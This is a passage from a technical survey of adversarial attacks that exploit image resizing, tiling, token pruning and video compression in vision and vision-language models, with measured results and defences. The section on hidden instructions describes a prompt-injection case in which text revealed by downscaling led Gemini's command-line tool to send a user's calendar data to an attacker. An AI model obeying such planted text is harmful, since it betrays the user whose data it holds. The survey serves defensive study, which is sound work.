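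The attacks in this experiment used only the model's labels, but the transfer works the same way for a perturbation computed from gradients. The attacker must know the resizing method and the target size, which they can often work out by sending test images. The experiment did not include area resizing, for which the formula predicts a perturbation about 4.6 times as long as the one at the model's resolution.

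### A different picture after shrinking

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker sets the few pixels that resizing uses so that the small image shows something else entirely. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automated the method in *Seeing is Not Believing*. Their best-known example is a picture of sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when software shrinks it.

OpenCV and Pillow resize an image in one direction and then the other, so the operation on a whole image $S$ is $LSR$, with one small matrix for each direction. For a target picture $T$, the attack solves

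$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert L(S + \Delta)R - T \rVert_\infty \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance and all pixel values must stay in the valid range. Xiao and colleagues made this manageable for large images by solving it one column or row at a time.

An image-scaling attack needs no model weights because the model correctly labels the image it receives. After resizing, that image is a real picture of a wolf, and a more accurate model would label it a wolf more reliably. Training a model to resist adversarial perturbations would not help either. The attack also does not limit how much a pixel can change, so a black pixel may become white, and people overlook it because its neighbours are unchanged.

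Xiao and colleagues tested four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services classified every photograph as a sheep or goat. Azure's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and said they were fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

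Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to the ratio of the window width $\sigma$ to the reduction factor $\beta$. When the window is narrow and the reduction is large, the pixels that affect the resized image are so sparse that changes to them are hard to see. An attacker can make these pixels sparser by supplying a larger image. Bilinear resizing with a fixed window uses up to 19% of a 1024-pixel image but only 1.2% of a 4096-pixel one.

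They tested this explanation on VGG-19 with 600 pairs of source and target images. The attack produced the target class almost every time against OpenCV and TensorFlow, and for 87% of pairs against Pillow's bilinear method. They also asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size images. Most participants missed the hidden picture with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the image was more than five times as wide and high as the model's input. Participants always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attack had to change so many pixels.

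This makes the tests on commercial services a little less alarming. The photographs in those tests measured 800 by 600 pixels, and Xiao and colleagues inferred that the services shrank them to between 224 and 256 pixels a side. With reductions of 2.3 to 3.6 times, the attack would probably have left visible traces in many of the photographs.

Xiao and colleagues expect cropping or filtering before the resizing to disrupt the hidden picture unless the attacker accounts for it. Lossy compression would probably damage it too, because the changes are confined to isolated pixels. If an operator cuts a scene into tiles close to the model's input size, $\beta$ is near 1 and the attacker has no ignored pixels to exploit.

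### Hidden instructions

Vision-language models can read text in images, so an attacker can hide a written instruction instead of a picture. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the model may follow an outsider's text as if it came from the user. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that the attack worked on products in general use: Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and programming interface; Vertex AI Studio; Google Assistant on an Android phone; and Genspark, another company's AI agent.

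The researchers first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and used the resulting distortions to identify each product's resizing method. They then adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of an image so that words stood out after shrinking. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The hidden text made the model send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image and required no confirmation.

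A news summary by AllMind AI reports that Google acknowledged the research but did not regard it as a vulnerability in the default configuration, since users must first disable safeguards. Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as the default setup of the Zapier connection, so the disagreement is partly about which default configuration to judge. Google's argument also covers only data theft, not why Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received a different one.

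Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but did not publish success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) gives rates for a similar attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its evidence is weak. It used only 20 images, and its abstract gives a success rate of 84.5% while its results give 87% and 91%.

The best measurements come from Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to draw heavily textured scenes, such as woven fabric or dense leaves, in which coarse light and dark areas formed letters. The texture obscured the letters at full size, and shrinking the image removed it. This method does not exploit pixels that resizing ignores. They counted a success when a model reported the text in the small version but not in the 512-pixel image. The table gives the average success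 rate for 300 images and four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Side of the small image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The attack therefore works mainly when software shrinks images far below the usual input sizes. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel case as a stress test. Even when models read the text, they rarely acted on it. In a simulated web-browsing task, the images raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.33% to 4.00% for one model and from 1.67% to 3.67% for another. The success criterion also depends on the models' outputs, so some of the hidden text may have been legible to people.

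### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is anti-aliasing, which makes every pixel in the large image contribute to the small one. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) tested it with TensorFlow's resizing function on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each resized to 2000 by 2000 pixels. Lohn hid a second picture in each photograph, designed to appear when the photograph was reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception v3. The other classifier, VGG16, takes 224 by 224 pixel images.

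| Classifier and resizing | Clean image, correct | Attacked image, visible picture's label | Attacked image, hidden picture's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, default | 86.9% | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Inception v3, anti-aliasing | 85.0% | 82.1% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, default | 71.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG16, anti-aliasing | 69.0% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

Anti-aliasing stopped the attack completely and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs the picture slightly. It can also make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower. The results for VGG16 show that an attacker who gets the input size wrong loses control of the label but can still halve the model's accuracy. According to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default in 2020.

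Area resizing gives similar protection. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks for it, and both produced the target class every time, but they had to overwrite so much of the image that the hidden picture was always visible. In the attack that spread its changes evenly, the typical change was about 95 steps out of 255.

Operators who need to keep a vulnerable resizing method can repair the image before resizing it. Quiring and colleagues replaced each pixel the method would use with the median of its neighbours. This blocked every attack and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images. It left the prediction unchanged for about 99% of clean images. The repair took roughly a tenth as long as running VGG-19 on the image. To defeat it, an attacker had to rewrite about 40% of the pixels around each pixel the method would use, but rewriting even 20% left obvious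 marks.

Trail of Bits considers searching for the safest resizing method unreliable, and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to shrink them, the company recommends showing the user the version the model receives and asking for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It did not measure how well previews work. Previews would do little for a system that processes thousands of images without a person looking at each one.

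The attack by Zhao and colleagues supports this caution about resizing methods. In a separate test on 100 images, it succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with area resizing, because averaging preserves coarse letters. Having a model read each image at several sizes, and rejecting the image if text appeared only in the small versions, reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attackers retrained their generator to evade this check, it still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. The check rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 4%. The model must also read every image ten times.

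Detection takes less work for the original kind of attack, which changes pixels at regular intervals. These changes produce peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, at positions determined by the image's sizes before and after resizing. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) looked for these peaks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. Their best detector made no errors when the attack replaced the whole picture, but the best accuracy was 89.8%, with false alarms on about 1% of clean images, when the attack changed only a small area. Changing a small area seems closer to what someone would do to hide or add one object in a large scene. Attackers who knew about the frequency test could evade it, but methods that compared the image with a repaired copy withstood them better.

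### Ordinary perturbations are harder to stop

None of these defences reliably stops an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Anti-aliasing and area resizing weaken a perturbation that the attacker computed without considering resizing. Lohn cites earlier work in which anti-aliasing partly protected against some adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the resizing method can make the same change to all the pixels that contribute to an output value, and averaging then preserves that change in full. With a budget of 8 steps per pixel, area resizing does not weaken this attack, although the pattern covers the whole image and may be easier to see.

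Median repair has the same weakness, since raising every pixel value in a neighbourhood by 8 also raises the median by 8. A preview would not help because the perturbation is as faint in the small image as in the large one. The frequency detectors are designed to find much larger changes at isolated pixels, and would probably miss a smooth pattern that changes pixel values by only a few steps. These are predictions based on how the defences work. Lohn and Quiring and colleagues tested their defences on image-scaling attacks, not on ordinary perturbations.

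*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) argues that defences easily block an attack that relies on resizing alone, and that a subtler attacker would combine it with an attack on the model's own weaknesses. The combined attack needs only faint changes to the pixels that resizing keeps, so the large image can look cleaner than it would after either attack alone.

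## Cutting large scenes into tiles and image tokens

Software runs a model on a large satellite scene one tile at a time because shrinking the whole scene to the model's input size would erase most of the objects in it. *You Only Look Twice* (Van Etten, 2018) gives the typical size of a commercial satellite image as about 16,000 pixels on each side, with cars at most about 15 pixels long. Shrinking that image to 512 pixels a side would leave each car at most about half a pixel long. When Van Etten reduced a 4,000-pixel aerial image to 416 pixels, a detector found none of its 1,142 cars.

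Dividing 16,000 by 512 gives 31.25, so the scene needs 32 rows and 32 columns, or 1,024 tiles. In practice the tiles overlap, so that an object at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. Van Etten's software overlaps them by 15% by default, which raises the count to 1,369. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) introduced the widely used tiling method SAHI and tested an overlap of 25%. This scene would need 1,764 tiles at that overlap.

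Smaller images may not need tiling. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) found that on drone photographs about 1,360 pixels wide, detectors trained to take the whole picture at 2,048 pixels did better than tiling with the usual merging method. On aerial images several thousand pixels wide, tiling did better if the software merged the tiles' results well.

### Merging the results

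Neighbouring tiles often report the same object, and the usual way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The software converts every detected box to scene coordinates and keeps the most confident one. It then deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats the process with the boxes that remain. It measures the overlap of two boxes $A$ and $B$ as intersection over union:

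$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one tile shows all of a 20-pixel-long vehicle and the next tile shows only 8 pixels of it. If the boxes are equally wide, their IoU is 8/20 = 0.4. With a commonly used threshold of 0.5, the software keeps both boxes and counts the vehicle twice.

Becker and colleagues avoid such fragments by averaging the raw outputs of all the tiles with those of a pass over the whole image, giving less weight to outputs near a tile's edge. If a tile covers a spot but its output shows nothing there, the average for that spot falls.

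### What changes for a perturbation

Tiling changes where a perturbation sits in the model's input, how much of it the model receives and what surrounds it, but cutting out a tile does not alter the pixel values inside it.

An attacker who computed the perturbation on one crop of the scene will rarely have guessed where the operator's tiles begin, so the pattern is usually shifted within the tile. How much the shift weakens the perturbation depends partly on the detector's grid. Van Etten notes that the standard YOLO detector reduces images by a factor of 32 internally. With 25% overlap, 512-pixel tiles start 384 pixels apart, which is exactly 12 times 32, so away from the edges the pattern lines up with the detector's grid the same way in every tile. With 15% overlap, the tiles start about 435 pixels apart, which is not a multiple of 32, so the alignment differs from tile to tile.

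A tile edge can also cut through the pattern. A 25% overlap is 128 pixels, or 38 metres at a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres. A car and the perturbation on it therefore always appear whole in at least one tile, but a 60-metre ship may not.

Detectors also use an object's surroundings as evidence, and an attacker may have placed part of the perturbation there. Any part that falls outside a tile has no effect on that tile's result. Hartnett and colleagues remark in a footnote that splitting images into tiles has little effect on the predictions of their detector, Faster R-CNN, because it examines many proposed regions of an image separately. They write that the main effect is to exclude regions that cross a tile boundary. They give no figures, and the remark is about the detector's behaviour on images that haven't been attacked. If it also holds for attacked images, a perturbation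 confined to the object should lose little of its effect when software tiles the scene.

Some newer systems make the tile grid harder to predict. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) first looks for promising regions and skips tiles that contain only background. An attacker can't work out this grid from the image size alone, but might hide an object by making its region look empty at the first stage.

### Hiding an object and inventing one

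With 25% overlap, about 44% of the scene lies in one tile, 44% in two and 11% in four. To hide an object where four tiles meet, the attacker has to fool the detector in all four, because non-maximum suppression keeps a box that only one tile reported. If the attack succeeds in each tile with probability 0.8, and the results are independent, it succeeds in all four with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

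Independence is doubtful, however, because all four tiles contain the same object with the same perturbation, and the same model processes them. If the results were always the same across tiles, the attack would succeed in all four 80% of the time. The actual rate is probably between this figure and the one for independent tiles. For example, if half the objects are easy to hide, with a success rate of 0.95 per tile, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but the attack succeeds in all four tiles about 50% of the time.

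Detection results differ between tiles even without an attack. *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019) reports that a detector often found objects in one overlapping tile that it had missed in another. An attacker who knows the grid can reduce these differences by optimising the perturbation for all four tiles at once, as in expectation over transformation.

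Creating a false detection is easier, since one tile may be enough. An attack that works in 20% of tiles would produce a false object in at least one of four tiles about 59% of the time, again assuming the tiles are independent.

Averaging changes this balance. Midway across the overlap of two tiles, the method of Becker and colleagues gives each tile half the weight of the whole-image pass. If all three passes report an object with a confidence of 0.9, the merged score is 0.9. If only one tile reports it, the score is 0.225, which may be too low for the software to report. A false object that appears in only one tile would therefore probably disappear. A real object would probably disappear too if the attacker hid it from the other tile and the whole-image pass, so the attacker no longer has to hide it from every pass.

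These are calculations, not measurements. Van Etten and Becker and colleagues tested tiling only on ordinary images. No one seems to have published an experiment that perturbs a whole scene, moves the tile grid and counts how many objects stay hidden after merging.

### The grid of image tokens

Researchers have measured the effect of a shifted grid for image tokens. Most vision-language models produce these tokens with a vision transformer, often from blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, replaced one block of each image with an optimised square, then moved the square without recomputing it. The table gives the share of images that each of two transformers misclassified.

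| Position of the square | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the original block | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| Moved by 1 pixel | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Moved by 16 pixels, onto the next block | 8.4% | 29.2% |
| Moved by 32 pixels | 4.3% | 18.2% |

A one-pixel shift made nearly all the attacks fail, while fewer failed after a shift of a whole block. Gu and colleagues call the squares highly effective after the larger shift, but that seems generous for DeiT-small, where the attack success rate fell by a factor of seven.

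Misalignment between an adversarial square and the model's image blocks protects the model only if the attacker doesn't account for it. When Gu and colleagues optimised the square at a random position, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) searched for the best positions in each image and reduced the same type of model to 0% accuracy, whether the squares matched the blocks or were centred on the corners between them. Both teams let the pixels inside the square take any value, so faint perturbations spread over a whole image may behave differently.

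### Large images in vision-language models

Vision-language models handle large images in two main ways. Some work at or near the native resolution, so a larger image produces more tokens. Others cut the image into tiles and add a downscaled copy of the whole image, as *Pyramid Token Pruning for High-Resolution Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes.

Companies often do not publish these details, but secrecy offers little protection. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found in *Steal the Patch Size* that ordinary queries to a commercial model can reveal its patch size (the width of its token blocks) and whether it resizes images to a fixed size. In their tests, Claude 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-VL worked near native resolution, while GPT-4o shrank images to 512 pixels and added crops of the original in its high-detail mode.

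Even a native-resolution model cannot take a full satellite scene, so an operator still has to cut or shrink it first. Dividing the scene into 16-pixel blocks would produce 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million blocks, while Qwen2.5-VL accepts about 16,000 tokens.

At native resolution, a perturbation avoids most of the damage from resizing but must suit the token grid, whose position depends on where the operator cropped the image. If the model receives both tiles and an overview, the perturbation may have to work at two scales. Suppose a 2,048-pixel image is reduced to a 512-pixel overview by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps its full strength in the tiles but vanishes from the overview. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps could use 4 for an alternating pattern and 4 for a pattern that is constant within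 each block, which the overview would retain. Whether the attacker needs both scales probably depends on the question. Counting small boats relies on the tiles, while naming the type of landscape may need only the overview.

*When Large Vision-Language Model Meets Large Remote Sensing Imagery* (2025) proposes processing very large overhead images by starting with a coarse version and fetching finer detail only for regions relevant to the user's question. A perturbation in a region that the model receives only at coarse resolution would be unlikely to affect its output.

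### Pruning and merging tokens

Computation in a language model grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so many systems reduce the number of tokens before or during processing. Pruning ranks tokens by importance and discards the lowest-ranked. The ranking is usually based on attention scores, which measure how heavily the model weights each token. Merging combines similar tokens into one, often by averaging them. Many methods prune first, then merge some of the discarded tokens into the ones they kept.

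Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, found that pruning kept the tokens most distorted by an existing attack and discarded cleaner ones. This happened in their tests on LLaVA, an open model with 576 tokens per image, because the attack distorted the highest-ranked tokens most and pruning keeps those tokens.

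That attack also wasted effort on tokens that would not survive. The team's own attack, CAGE, concentrates on the likely survivors without knowing how many tokens the operator keeps. If $r_i$ is the rank of token $i$, counting from 0, and $K$ is the unknown number of tokens kept, the token survives with probability

$$\pi_i = P(K > r_i)$$

CAGE maximises the average distortion weighted by these probabilities:

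$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i d_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

where $d_i$ measures how far the attack has turned token $i$ away from its original direction. If $K$ could be anything from 16 to 192, the top 16 tokens receive full weight, a token of rank 104 about half and one of rank 192 none. A second term in the objective raises the ranking of the most distorted tokens.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and VQA-v2, which asks general questions. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each dataset and a perturbation budget of only 2. Rows with 16 to 192 tokens are averages over five compression methods.

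| Tokens kept | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, existing attack | TextVQA, CAGE | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, existing attack | VQA-v2, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 57.5 | 34.7 | 26.5 | 74.5 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| 192 | 56.7 | 33.5 | 23.4 | 73.4 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 64 | 53.4 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 25.5 | 15.7 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 |
| 0 (no image) | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

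Tests with the existing attack make compressed models look more robust than they are. On VQA-v2, the model kept 75% of its clean accuracy with all its tokens and 82% with only 16, so compression appeared to help. Under the CAGE attack, it kept 66% with all tokens and 70% with 16. With 64 tokens, CAGE left the model barely more accurate than it was with no image. Some of CAGE's advantage is unrelated to compression, since it was also the stronger attack on the uncompressed model. On TextVQA, it lowered accuracy by 8.2 points more than the existing attack with all tokens and by 12.2 points more with 64.

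A perturbation can also cause failures that appear only when pruning is on. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) altered only the parts of an image that the model ranked least important, so that their tokens rose in the ranking and displaced the useful ones. With 20% of tokens kept, accuracy fell by 56.6% on average, while the uncompressed model kept 92% of its accuracy on the same images. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about which objects were present fell from 82.0% to 6.1% with pruning, but only from 95.5% to 87.5% without it.

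The researchers traced the problem to unstable token rankings. When they added random noise to images but pruned tokens using the clean images' rankings, most of the lost accuracy returned. An operator who prunes more heavily at busy times could therefore see errors that disappear when someone later reruns the image with all its tokens.

This attack had the advantages of access to the model's weights, knowledge of the compression method and a budget of 32, sixteen times that of CAGE. A version for unknown models added a conspicuous border that took up about 30% of the token blocks. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the January attack, which was designed for pruning inside the language model, on two methods that prune tokens before they reach the model. It caused pruning-only failures on just 2% to 4% of the questions that the model had answered correctly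 before the attack.

Li and colleagues' own attack requires only the image encoder's weights. It lowers the ranking of important tokens but preserves their content, so the uncompressed model can still use them. Across four compression methods and three datasets, it caused failures that occurred only with pruning in 20.35% of cases on average, and fooled the uncompressed model in 6.92%.

Pruning can also make a model less vulnerable. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) improved resistance to harmful requests by discarding the tokens that least matched the accompanying text. Most earlier pruning rules brought little or no such benefit. The attack studies used general photographs and questions, so the rate of these failures on tiled satellite scenes remains unmeasured.

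## Video compression and frame sampling

Video goes through two steps that still images don't. A codec, the software that compresses and decompresses video, stores most frames only as changes to other frames. Other software then picks some of the decoded frames for the model. A perturbation that stays the same throughout a video is more likely to survive each step than one that changes from frame to frame, and a perturbation in a single frame is the least likely to survive.

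### Whole frames and differences

H.264, a widely used codec, and its successor H.265 store an occasional frame whole, much as JPEG stores a photograph. They divide the other frames into blocks. For each block, the encoder searches a frame it has already processed for a close match and stores the offset to that match, called a motion vector. It then subtracts the match from the block and stores the remainder, quantised as in JPEG. If $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the previous decoded frame and $v$ the motion vector, the decoder rebuilds block $b$ of frame $t$ as

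$$\hat{x}_t(b) = \hat{x}_{t-1}(b+v) + Q\big(x_t(b) - \hat{x}_{t-1}(b+v)\big)$$

where $Q$ stands for the losses from quantisation.

Suppose the scene is still and a block has no content at some spatial frequency, so its clean coefficient is 0 in every frame. The encoder stores frame 1 whole and rounds the coefficient to a multiple of 20. It stores frame 2 as a difference and rounds more coarsely, to a multiple of 28. The table shows what happens to three perturbations of size 12.

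| Perturbation | Added to frame 1 | Frame 1 decoded | Added to frame 2 | Difference | Difference stored | Frame 2 decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both frames | +12 | +20 | +12 | −8 | 0 | +20 |
| Only in frame 2 | 0 | 0 | +12 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed in frame 2 | +12 | +20 | −12 | −32 | −28 | −8 |

The fixed perturbation survives because the decoder copies it from frame 1. The perturbation added only to frame 2 vanishes, although the same change would have survived in a frame stored whole. The reversed perturbation survives, weakened, but the encoder has to store data for it in every frame. If a bit-rate limit forces the encoder to round differences to multiples of more than 64, the difference of −32 becomes 0 and frame 2 repeats the +20, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

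When the camera moves, as on a drone flying over a landscape, the encoder copies each block from wherever its content was in the previous frame, along with any perturbation there. A pattern fixed to the screen no longer matches the copy, so it ends up in the remainder, as a changing pattern does. A pattern that moves with the scene still takes almost no data to store. Printed patches on the ground, such as those that Hartnett and colleagues filmed from a drone, automatically move with the scene.

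Perturbations can also change the motion vectors. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated political video, examines how easily this happens. An encoder compares candidate matches by their average difference from the block. A perturbation within a budget of ε in both frames can change each average by at most 2ε, so a motion vector is certain to survive only if the best match leads the second best by more than 4ε. The median lead was 0.15 to 0.34 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and with a budget of 1 step, only 5% to 11% of blocks were certain to keep their vectors. This matters for detectors that read motion vectors directly. A model that reads decoded pixels is probably affected much less, because nearly tied matches give nearly the same picture.

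### Which frames the model receives

Most video models process only a small share of the frames. According to *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), some models sample frames uniformly, while others choose them by detecting scene changes or using a learned measure of importance. Uniform sampling can mean a fixed number of frames per video or a fixed rate, such as one frame per second.

If a model samples 8 evenly spaced frames from a 10-second video at 30 frames per second (300 frames), the samples are 1.25 seconds apart. With a random starting offset, the chance that the model samples a single altered frame is 8/300, or 2.7%. If the attacker alters a one-second block, the chance that a sample falls inside it is 1/1.25, or 80%. The table compares this with two other ways of sampling the same video.

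| Part altered | 8 frames per video | 1 frame per second | 64 frames per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2.7% | 3.3% | 21.3% |
| Half a second | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| One second | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of uniform sampling differ more for long videos. In a 10-minute video, 8 samples are 75 seconds apart, so the chance that one lands in a one-second block falls to 1.3%. At one frame per second, the chance stays at 100%.

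Spreading out the altered frames changes the odds that the model receives any of them, but doesn't raise the average number it receives. If an attacker alters four frames exactly 2.5 seconds apart in the 10-second video, the 8 samples include either all four or none, and the chance of all four is 2.7%. If the four frames fall at different points within the 1.25-second sampling interval, the model has a 10.7% chance of receiving one and never receives more than one.

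Many programs sample frames without a random offset, so an attacker who knows the program and the exact length of the video can work out which frames the program will take and alter only those. Trimming a fraction of a second from the start of the video would defeat this attack.

Frame selection based on content is harder to predict. A scene-change detector responds to large differences between frames, so a perturbation that changes each pixel by only a few intensity steps would rarely trigger it. A learned selector is a neural network, so an attacker could perhaps manipulate which frames it selects, as other attacks manipulate the ranking of image tokens.

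Even when an altered frame is sampled, the model combines it with clean frames, which can weaken the attack. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured this effect on their own detector, Tau-Anchor, which represents each of 11 frames as a fixed-length vector and averages the vectors. An attacker who alters three frames controls only 3/11 of the average, however strong the alterations. In one test, attacks on three frames with a budget of 32 hid 8% of generated clips from the detector, while attacks on all 11 frames with a budget of only 4 hid about 6% of clips from the same benchmark. Tau-Anchor was trained to resist perturbations, so a few altered frames might have more effect on an ordinary model.

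### Perturbations for unknown timing

The timing problem is older than today's video models. In 2019, *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* dealt with classifiers that cut a live stream into short clips. An attacker who adds a perturbation to the stream doesn't know where each clip begins. The paper's solution was a short perturbation that repeats in a loop, optimised to work from any starting point. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with shifts in time as the transformations:

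$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log P(y \mid x + \delta^{(\tau)})\big]$$

Here $\delta^{(\tau)}$ is the looped perturbation started $\tau$ frames late, and $y$ is the attacker's chosen class. With a loop of 16 frames and clips of 16 consecutive frames, the perturbation has to work at all 16 alignments. If the model skips frames, the gap between samples is also unknown, and the attacker would have to average over the likely gaps too.

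Repeating a single pattern in every frame makes all the alignments identical, so the attacker doesn't need to optimise over them. On a still scene, the codec also preserves such a pattern best. But the attacker can no longer fit the pattern to each frame, so the same pattern has to work on whatever the video shows.

In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) slowed video models down instead of making them answer wrongly. They used the model's weights to optimise one small patch, which they placed in the same corner of every frame. The patch makes the model write very long answers to yes-or-no questions, which could delay a decision in a self-driving car. On driving videos, it raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average answer length from 28 tokens (words or word fragments) to 334, and its response time from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. Two older attacks that spread faint changes over the sampled frames produced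 answers of only 31 and 33 tokens, about the same as random noise.

Tang and colleagues argue that video models dilute such faint changes when they sample frames and combine information across them. The comparison is weak evidence for the claim about sampling, because the older attacks altered the same frames that the model sampled. The older attacks were also designed for still images and had different objectives, and a patch can change its pixels much more than a faint perturbation can.

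The remaining approach is to perturb every frame separately, so that the model receives only altered frames however it samples the video. Iterative attacks do this slowly because a five-minute video at 30 frames a second has 9,000 frames, and each needs many gradient calculations. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce a perturbation for any frame in a single pass. It processes up to 300 frames at once and can perturb a video of several minutes within seconds.

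### Attacks on video-language models

Zhang and colleagues trained their network, CAVALRY-V, using the weights of one small model, InternVL2.5-1B, with a budget of 16. They then tested it on seven other models without using those models' weights. The table gives each model's average score on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos lasting 30 seconds to 6 minutes. The middle column gives scores under X-Transfer, an existing attack that adds one fixed pattern to every frame.

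| Model | No attack | One fixed pattern | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V lowered the scores by about 10% on average. The 22.8% that Zhang and colleagues highlight is how much larger the total drop was than that of the best rival attack on each model. They did not report scores for random noise of the same size, which may account for some of the 10%. The fixed pattern achieved almost four-fifths of CAVALRY-V's effect. The two attacks differ in more than timing, but the result suggests that an attacker loses little by repeating one pattern.

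The attacker altered every frame, so they did not need to know how the models sampled frames. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they compressed the altered videos before testing them, so we can't tell from the scores whether the perturbations survive compression.

One of their other measurements gives a hint. They calculated how well each perturbation follows the movement in the video:

$$\mathrm{NFC} = 1 - \frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1}) - \delta_t \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta_t \rVert_2}$$

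where $W$ moves the previous frame's perturbation along with the scene. The numerator resembles the remainder that a codec would have to store. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, so the mismatch was only 16% of the perturbation's length, while random noise scored −0.53. A codec should therefore be able to copy most of CAVALRY-V's perturbation from frame to frame.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of trustworthiness in video models, found much weaker effects on models that the attacker had not used. The team computed perturbations with a budget of 8 on three open models, altering only the frames that each model sampled. The attacks changed 85% to 94% of the models' correct answers to wrong ones. The team then kept 1,523 successful attacks, joined the 8 altered frames from each into an 8-second video, and showed the videos to 19 other models. On average, these models' accuracy was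 2.2 percentage points lower than on videos made from the clean frames.

| Model | Clean frames | Altered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 91.5% | 91.1% |

Frame sampling can't explain the small effect. The attacker knew which frames the three original models sampled, and the finished videos contained no clean frames for the other 19 models to sample. Potter and colleagues conclude that the perturbations were fairly specific to the models they were made for. The team does not name the codec it used to join the frames, so compression may also have contributed.

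*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) altered only keyframes, chosen partly by how much movement the video contained. It used a budget of 16 and tested 100 videos for each of two tasks, classification and captioning. Across the 16 models with reported classification results, accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on average. GPT-4o went from 69% to 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55% to 50%, while Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 52% to 54%. Captioning results varied more. The share of captions judged correct fell from 66% to 49% for LLaVA-Video-7B and from 43% to 24% for ShareGPT4Video-8B, but did not change for VideoLLaMA3-7B.

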